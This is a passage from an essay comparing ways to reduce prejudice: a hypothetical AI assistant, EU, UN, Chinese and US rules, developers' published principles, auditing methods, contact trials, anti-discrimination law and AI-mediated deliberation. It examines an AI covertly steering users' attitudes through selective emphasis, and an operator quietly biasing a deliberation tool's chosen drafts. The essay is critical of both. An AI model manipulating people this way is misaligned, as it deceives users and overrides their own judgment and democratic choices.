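
Friendly controllers would have to be in charge about three quarters of the time just to avoid making things worse. The figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds generally, because persuasion has some downside whichever way it shifts attitudes.

People who disagree about which attitudes are prejudiced may still agree on how to decide what an AI is allowed to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI rather than the true morality. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone. Building it into powerful machines would therefore mean imposing it on those who disagreed, which Gabriel, like Pettit, calls domination.

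Gabriel considers several ways of finding fair principles. One is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. This is close to the reversal test, since a person who might turn out to be a minority tenant, a hostile landlord or neither would want protection from whoever controls the assistant. Another is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are Gabriel's main example, because people defend them on religious, contractual and practical grounds, in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

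A consensus of this kind could conflict with what a government or its voters wanted. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there, and thinks that designers may need to build in protection against oppressive practices, even popular ones. If most of the city voted to have the assistant turn residents against the minority, human rights would be a reason to refuse.

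Human rights give much less guidance on making people friendlier. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but rule out only certain acts, while rights to positive benefits give designers more direction but have less support worldwide. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. A review of 84 of them, which Gabriel cites, found growing agreement on words such as "fairness" and "transparency" but substantial disagreement about what the words require. Companies and other private bodies wrote the largest share, and people in Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them. People who endorse "fairness" may still disagree about whether a landlord who rents to members of a minority but never invites them to dinner should become friendlier.

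## Do current laws and developers' rules allow it?

Governments and AI companies have written rules about how an AI may influence people, though few of these rules mention prejudice. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose the city's assistant helps residents with essays, recipes and holiday plans. Everything it writes is true, but without telling residents, it chooses examples and suggestions that make them feel warmer toward the minority.

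### The European Union's ban on manipulation

If the city were in the European Union, the main obstacle would be Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that several conditions must all hold for the ban to apply. The system must use a forbidden technique that materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

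The assistant probably uses a forbidden technique. The Act lists subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques but doesn't define them. The European Commission reads "subliminal" broadly enough to include influencing people's opinions without their noticing the effect. One of its examples is drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. The ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate the residents, because it also covers techniques that a system learns in training.

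Distorted behaviour is harder to show, since feeling warmer towards a minority is not behaviour. The guidelines mention interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Act requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, such as renting a flat to a minority family. The developer can't easily deny that it wants such decisions, because the minority gains little from feelings that don't change how people act. But the influence must also be substantial, and the hidden arguments in the basic-income trial had very little effect on people.

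Even a much stronger assistant would probably escape the ban because of the last condition, significant harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a resident who lets his flat to good tenants has suffered none of these. He has lost some control over his own opinions, which is the kind of loss the ban exists to prevent, but that loss is not on the list. The European Commission even gives a similar case that it considers legal, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. (Smokers presumably went to that chatbot for help with their habits, whereas the resident wanted a recipe.)

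The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which a system explains its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to make up their own minds. An assistant that openly invited residents to talk about the minority would meet this description. The one that hid its aim would not, but Article 5 would prohibit it only if it was likely to cause significant harm.

The same assistant with the opposite instructions would be more likely to break the ban. If it steered landlords into refusing minority tenants, it could cause those tenants serious financial and psychological harm, and the guidelines give incitement to violence against minorities as an example of what the ban covers. Teaching minority tenants to accept such treatment would also risk breaking the law. Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable, which can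 include ethnic minorities, and it doesn't require proof that they were unable to make an informed decision. If the assistant exploited tenants' insecurity to stop them contesting inflated rents, they would lose money.

EU consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to affect what people buy, whether or not they cause significant harm. A recommendation for a minority-owned café might therefore be easier to challenge than a change in someone's feelings.

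Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed extending the ban from behaviour to preferences, which they define as mental processes that produce a sense of liking or disliking. This is close to what psychologists call an attitude. They argue that an AI could change someone's preferences now and harmfully affect their behaviour much later, so a law that covers only behaviour would miss the cause. They were commenting on a 2023 draft, but the final article also refers only to behaviour.

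Later changes have not closed the gap. In October 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act* page still referred readers to the 2025 guidelines. New prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Adding preferences would not settle the test case by itself. If the law still required significant harm, it still wouldn't cover the assistant. Without that requirement, regulators would have to distinguish manipulation from the normal way a good film or a well-chosen playlist changes people's tastes. They would also have to detect the change, which could take a trial with thousands of participants.

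### A right to one's own opinions

Human rights law comes closer to addressing the residents' complaint. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, gives everyone "the right to hold opinions without interference", and Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict expression within limits, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, holds that they may never restrict opinions. A government can therefore punish a resident for inciting violence against the minority, but not for disliking the minority.

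Lawyers have much less guidance on what counts as interference. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in a 2021 report that freedom of thought includes not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them, and not having them impermissibly altered. He suggested judging whether an alteration is permissible by looking at consent, concealment, power imbalances and harm.

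The assistant does badly on the first three. Residents have not agreed to the influence and don't know about it, and the developer knows far more about them than they know about the developer. The defence would again be that nobody was harmed, but harm is only one of several considerations here.

Shaheed's report is not binding, and the covenant binds only governments that have ratified it. China, for example, has signed but not ratified it. A city council that ran the hidden programme could face a complaint directly, but a private company could face one only through national law. Governments are supposed to use that law to protect people's rights from companies as well.

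By contrast, Article 7 of the 1965 convention against racial discrimination requires governments to take "immediate and effective measures" in teaching, education, culture and information to combat prejudices that lead to racial discrimination. A government that has joined both treaties can't ignore such prejudices, but it must also respect people's freedom to form their own opinions. An open campaign can satisfy both treaties, but a secret one probably violates the covenant.

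### Governments that choose the content

Some governments go further and tell AI companies which values their products should express. China's 2023 interim measures require public generative AI services to uphold the twelve "core socialist values", which include harmony, equality and friendliness. The measures also forbid content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination. Making residents friendlier to the minority fits these rules well.

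However, the Chinese measures also forbid content that undermines national unity. An assistant might be allowed to encourage warmth toward a minority's food and music but not sympathy for its demands for self-government. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, so officials may well learn what an assistant promotes. Separate rules from 2022 require companies to tell users about recommendation algorithms and let them switch the recommendations off. If an assistant works by choosing what people see, its secrecy could be a bigger problem in China than its aim.

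In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgements into these models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

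If officials regarded warmth toward the minority as an ideological judgement, the assistant would break this rule by hiding its aim but might comply by disclosing it. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documentation of their models. None of this applies to an assistant sold only to the public.

These governments disagree about substance as well as procedure. An assistant in China could probably offer Devine's habit-breaking training, which starts by showing people their own bias, as a way to promote equality. A US federal contractor whose model mentioned the training unprompted might be accused of promoting a dogma. Neither government is neutral about prejudice, since China uses its rules to encourage chosen attitudes and the US government, in its order, treats certain explanations of prejudice as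 ideology.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's rules are the most explicit about this kind of influence. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, rules out hidden agendas and the use of selective emphasis to create false impressions, even if every statement is true. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Because Claude talks with so many people, Anthropic worries that nudging them toward Claude's views could have "an outsized effect on society", and wants Claude to encourage independent thinking. By default, Claude should be balanced on political and social topics and not volunteer political opinions.

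Anthropic also tells Claude to treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. The hidden assistant fails that test, but an open conversation about the minority could pass it, particularly if the resident had asked for one.

The rules are less clear when another business builds the assistant on Claude. Such businesses can turn off Claude's default of balance, for example to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice. They can also keep their instructions confidential, though Claude must not deny having any. They cannot have Claude use deceptive tactics that could harm users, but a council could argue, as it might in a European court, that its secret harmed nobody. The rule against hidden agendas should still lead Claude to refuse, but Anthropic expects it to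 use judgement in many such cases, and honesty is not among the absolute limits.

OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Hidden steering conflicts with two of its five core values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The other is honesty and transparency, including about what the model does.

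An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had more specific rules against steering users in pursuit of the model's own agenda and against taking on extra goals such as enforcing morality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these rules probably survive in some form. An OpenAI model that decided by itself to make the city friendlier would break these rules.

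Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change some of the defaults, as they can with Claude. But for its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. That would rule out the sort of instruction that someone at xAI gave Grok.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model is capable enough to need extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Making one city slightly friendlier is far below that threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework in April 2025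 and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

### What outsiders can check

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Hidden steering toward warmth | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Probably legal | The law and guidelines; authorities can investigate |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Governments that have ratified it | Probably a violation if a government does it | Little, unless someone reveals the programme |
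| China's 2023 measures | Public AI services in China | Aim probably acceptable if it suits the state | The rules, but little of what companies file |
| US order of July 2025 | Companies selling models to federal agencies | Probably a breach unless disclosed | The order; agencies see sellers' documents |
| Anthropic's constitution | Nobody by law | Against the rules | The text and the model's behaviour |
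| OpenAI's Model Spec | Nobody by law | Against the rules in ChatGPT | The text and the model's behaviour |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Nobody by law | Too mild to count | The text and whatever test results Google publishes |

The developers' documents forbid more than the European ban does, but the companies can rewrite them at any time. OpenAI revised its Spec in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again ten weeks later. Publishing a promise still has some legal effect, because American and European authorities can act against companies that mislead consumers about their products. Publication also lets people tell which behaviour a company intended, as Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* points out.

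A company can also break its promises by accident. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026).

European authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 5 up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to them, but few residents will complain about an influence they haven't noticed. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers are for enforcing separate rules on the makers of general-purpose models. The unit that does the evaluations has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

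An outside auditor could look for hidden steering without the company's help by sending the assistant thousands of ordinary requests, half mentioning the minority and half a comparable group. Suppose it adds a flattering detail to 2% of replies about the comparison group and 3% of replies about the minority. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the auditor would need about

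7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

replies about each group. Software can collect that many cheaply, but a difference could also come from the text on which the developer trained the model, so it would not prove that anyone intended it.

An auditor using new accounts would also miss an assistant that starts steering a resident only after learning, over months of conversation, that the resident is hostile. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its own Claude apps, but these would not help an investigator if the developer had trained the habit into the model or a council had added its own confidential instructions. The investigator would then need access to the company's or the council's internal records.

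## Could changing laws and conduct do more than changing minds?

A landlord who turns minority tenants away is easier to catch than an assistant that subtly makes people like a minority more, which an auditor might need thousands of replies to detect. A city can also ban such discrimination without examining the landlord's feelings. In the imaginary district, exclusion would reduce the minority's happiness by 5,000 units, while the hostility itself reduces it by 1,000. A law or habit that reliably prevented exclusion would therefore do far more for the minority than ending the hostility. The argument for changing people's feelings would then have to rest on the remaining 1,000 units.

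### Football, computers and radio

Several field trials have changed people's behaviour without much changing their opinion of the other group. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes a trial in northern Iraq that recruited amateur Christian footballers who had fled the Islamic State. Many Iraqi Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in its attacks. Mousa randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Muslim or all Christian, for a two-month league.

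Christians on mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely than Christians on other teams to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were also 13 points more likely to accept a place on a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. Some were still training with their old team-mates, but 15% of the mixed teams had recruited new Muslim players.

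Away from football, Mousa found no clear change, with one exception. Players from mixed teams were no more likely to attend a mixed dinner, or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes' drive away. They were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims just as much for Christian suffering. But they agreed more with statements about national unity (by 0.43 SD), especially that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary. The restaurant was a demanding test because a persecuted minority may have good reasons to avoid Mosul, while a hostile majority in a peaceful city has less to fear from eating with its neighbours.

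*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) reports an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where riots between Christians and Muslims killed 1,295 people in 2000, by an official count. Scacco and Warren drew a random sample of 849 young men from poor neighbourhoods and offered 549 a free sixteen-week computer course. They randomly assigned each student to a religiously mixed class or one of his own religion. Students worked in pairs on a shared laptop, and the lessons never mentioned prejudice.

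The trial did not find that mixed classes reduced agreement with stereotypes about the other religion. It could easily have detected an effect of 0.43 SD, the average in Pettigrew and Tropp's review of contact, but it would probably have missed one of 0.08 SD, which Lowe found. The classes may therefore have changed attitudes slightly.

The men also played a game in which they could share 100 naira (about 50 US cents) with someone whose first name revealed his religion. Men who had taken no course gave 1.9 naira less to recipients of the other religion than to those of their own. The gap was 1.7 naira after a mixed class and 5.4 naira after a same-religion class. Mixed classes therefore did better than same-religion classes mainly because the same-religion classes increased discrimination, perhaps by giving students new friends of their own faith. When the recipients were strangers rather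 than classmates, the difference between the two kinds of class was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

But people of the other religion did receive more from men in mixed classes, an average of 28.3 naira compared with 23.8 from men who had taken no course. The gap doesn't reflect this because the men had become more generous to everybody. Scacco and Warren suggest that winning a place on a valuable course made them feel fortunate. If happiness is the goal, a programme that makes people kinder to everyone may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce their favouritism.

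In Rwanda, where a radio station had helped to incite the 1994 genocide, Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested whether radio could help repair the damage. She grouped 12 communities into similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear a year of *New Dawn*, a soap opera about two feuding villages whose young people fall in love and campaign for peace. The other community heard a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community.

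*New Dawn* changed its listeners' sense of how people should behave. Paluck estimates that someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had roughly a 40% chance after a year of the programme. Listeners also agreed more that people should speak up when they disagree. But the programme did not persuade them of its lessons about violence and trauma, and the only two significant changes in belief were contrary to what it taught.

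The *New Dawn* listeners also voiced more disagreement in practice. At the end, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and recordings of the programme and discreetly noted how people decided to share them. In the health communities, somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to a local official, and the discussion ended there. Those six communities raised one dissenting opinion in total, while the *New Dawn* communities raised seven.

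These counts are small, and arguing about a stereo is very different from treating another ethnic group fairly. The distinction between norms and beliefs is also less clear than it sounds, because what someone would tell their children about marriage is partly their own opinion. Still, the trial suggests that people can change how they act in public before they change their minds, which is useful if the harm comes from public conduct.

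### What a law changes

A court ruling can change what people across a whole country think is normal. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision to legalise same-sex marriage nationwide. They surveyed the same 1,063 people repeatedly from March until four weeks after the ruling, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* People's own opinions did not change, but liberals and conservatives alike suddenly thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage.

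An experiment before the ruling had a slightly different result. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* reports that Tankard and Paluck recruited more than 1,600 people and had some read that a favourable ruling was likely and others that it was unlikely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that those who expected a favourable ruling thought the public more supportive and became more supportive themselves. So a ruling might change personal views, and four weeks may have been too short to see it. The real ruling also applied to everyone at once, which left no comparison group.

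Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues analysed about a million tests of anti-gay bias that visitors to the Project Implicit website took over 12 years. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) reports that bias in a state fell about twice as fast after it legalised same-sex marriage as before. In the 15 states that never legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias rose just after the Supreme Court required them to allow it.

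It is hard to tell how much of this the laws caused. A University of Virginia study found that bias was falling in every demographic group and seemed to be falling faster over time. Suppose bias drops by 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth, for reasons unrelated to any law. In a state that legalises after the second year, the average yearly drop will rise from 1.5 points to 3.5, and the law will appear to have more than doubled the pace.

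Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing states within the same year, because states legalised at different times over 11 years. That doesn't help if a state passed its law because its residents' attitudes were changing faster than other people's, or if the campaign for the law had changed those attitudes. Hehman accepts that laws and attitudes may influence each other.

The rise in the other 15 states is no easier to interpret. Hehman suggests that too few people there were ready to accept the ruling, but those states differed from the rest in many ways, and something else may have increased hostility at the time. Other studies also suggest a backlash. Perrin, Smith and colleagues surveyed 407 adults in separate samples before and after the ruling and found more prejudice among conservatives, though no overall change (*Differential Effects of the US Supreme Court’s Same-Sex Marriage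 Decision*, 2017). Turnbull-Dugarte found a backlash as far away as Israel (*Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, 2020). But Bishin and colleagues found no backlash after the court's 2013 rulings. Some hardening of attitudes among people who already objected seems plausible, and a city that imposed a law on a hostile district should expect it.

A law can help the people it is meant to help whether or not it changes attitudes. From 1966, American hospitals had to desegregate to receive money from Medicare, the new public health insurance for the elderly. The economists Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone attribute much of the sharp fall in Black infant deaths in Mississippi over the next few years to desegregation. For a baby with pneumonia, getting a hospital bed mattered far more than how the staff felt about her. Suicide attempts among gay and lesbian students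 also fell after states legalised same-sex marriage, though nobody knows how much their classmates' attitudes contributed.

### A machine that drafts agreements

An AI could also help people settle their differences without steering them toward any particular attitude. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that legitimate decisions rest on free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

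A small group, typically five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, the model drafts new statements in response, and the group votes on the result.

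The trials involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, roughly equivalent to 4 people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. The revised statements accommodated dissenters while keeping to the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample had similar results.

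In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues consider whether such tools could let many more people take part in serious discussion on equal terms. But people may not want to take part. In a 2025 survey experiment in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse.

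The Habermas Machine shapes attitudes, since people's views ended up closer together than they began. It differs from the city's assistant because its designers did not choose which views people should reach. But they did choose agreement as the goal, and agreement can be bad for people left out of the discussion. The minority makes up about 1% of the imaginary district, so if groups of five were chosen at random, about 95 in every 100 would discuss the minority with none of its members present. A statement opposing a hostel for refugees could win unanimous approval, which would fully meet the designers' goal.

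Organisers could reserve places for the minority, or rule out statements that deny anyone equal rights. Both are good ideas, but each brings back a judgement about which outcomes are acceptable. An easier method for a dishonest operator would be to pick the friendliest draft whenever several were almost equally popular. Over thousands of discussions, this would steer the city even though every group approved its own statement. Publishing all the drafts and their predicted rankings would let outsiders check for this.

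### How the routes compare

| Route | Effect | Durability | Intrusion | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation with an AI | About 0.12 SD less prejudice | Between a third and all of it after five weeks | Works on feelings, but people can refuse | Depends on what the operator publishes |
| Mixed teams and classes | Can be large among people who meet, small beyond them | Six months for joint training in Iraq | Low if people choose to join | Participants can see who runs it |
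| Drama about norms | Modest change in norms and group conduct | Unknown after the broadcasts end | Works on people's sense of what is acceptable | Anyone can listen and object |
| Anti-discrimination law | Can be large where officials can see the conduct | Lasts while the law is in force and officials apply it | Forces conduct, leaves feelings alone | Courts and elections |
| AI-mediated deliberation | Agreement up about 8 points | Little evidence | Works on opinions, with no chosen side | Members can reject the statement |

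The law does best on effect and accountability, but open conversation is gentler, because a landlord can close a chat window but can't ignore a fine. Anyone who thinks force is worse than talk might therefore want the city to try open conversation first. That seems right for unfriendliness, but not for refusing someone a home, because the delay would hurt the tenant. Hidden steering is no gentler than the law, because the landlord can at least read a statute, contest it in court and go on disliking whoever he wants.

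Laws can address only some of what makes a minority unhappy. A tenant can complain that a landlord gave her flat to someone else, and an investigator can send him two similar applicants to see whether he treats them differently. But no court can make her neighbours say good morning or invite her children to a birthday party. Mixed sports teams and accurate information about what neighbours think could help with this. An assistant could contribute without trying to change anyone's feelings, by telling residents about a local league or explaining to a tenant how to complain.

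### Laws need votes

Advocates of changing minds can reasonably reply that people have to pass these laws and then keep them. Anti-gay bias was generally falling or stable before states legalised same-sex marriage, so friendlier attitudes may have made the laws possible. The canvassers in Miami went door to door because they feared that voters would turn against an existing legal protection. In the imaginary district, the hostile residents could repeal any law that protected the minority.

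Laws can change long before attitudes do. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage. A Gallup poll the following year found that only 20% of Americans approved of such marriages, and approval did not reach half until the 1990s. The ruling survived partly because it was upheld by judges who didn't have to win elections. Legal protection of this kind lasts only as long as judges uphold it and officials obey them, so a minority can't rely on it forever.

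A protective law also requires a smaller change in voters' attitudes than the assistant was meant to produce. Someone can dislike his neighbours and still think the hospital should treat their children. Campaigners have to convince him about equal treatment, but his rating of the minority can stay at 40. They can make their case openly, and he can dispute it. If they lose the vote, they can go to court or campaign again. An assistant that secretly softened voters' attitudes to save the law would be deciding the election for them.
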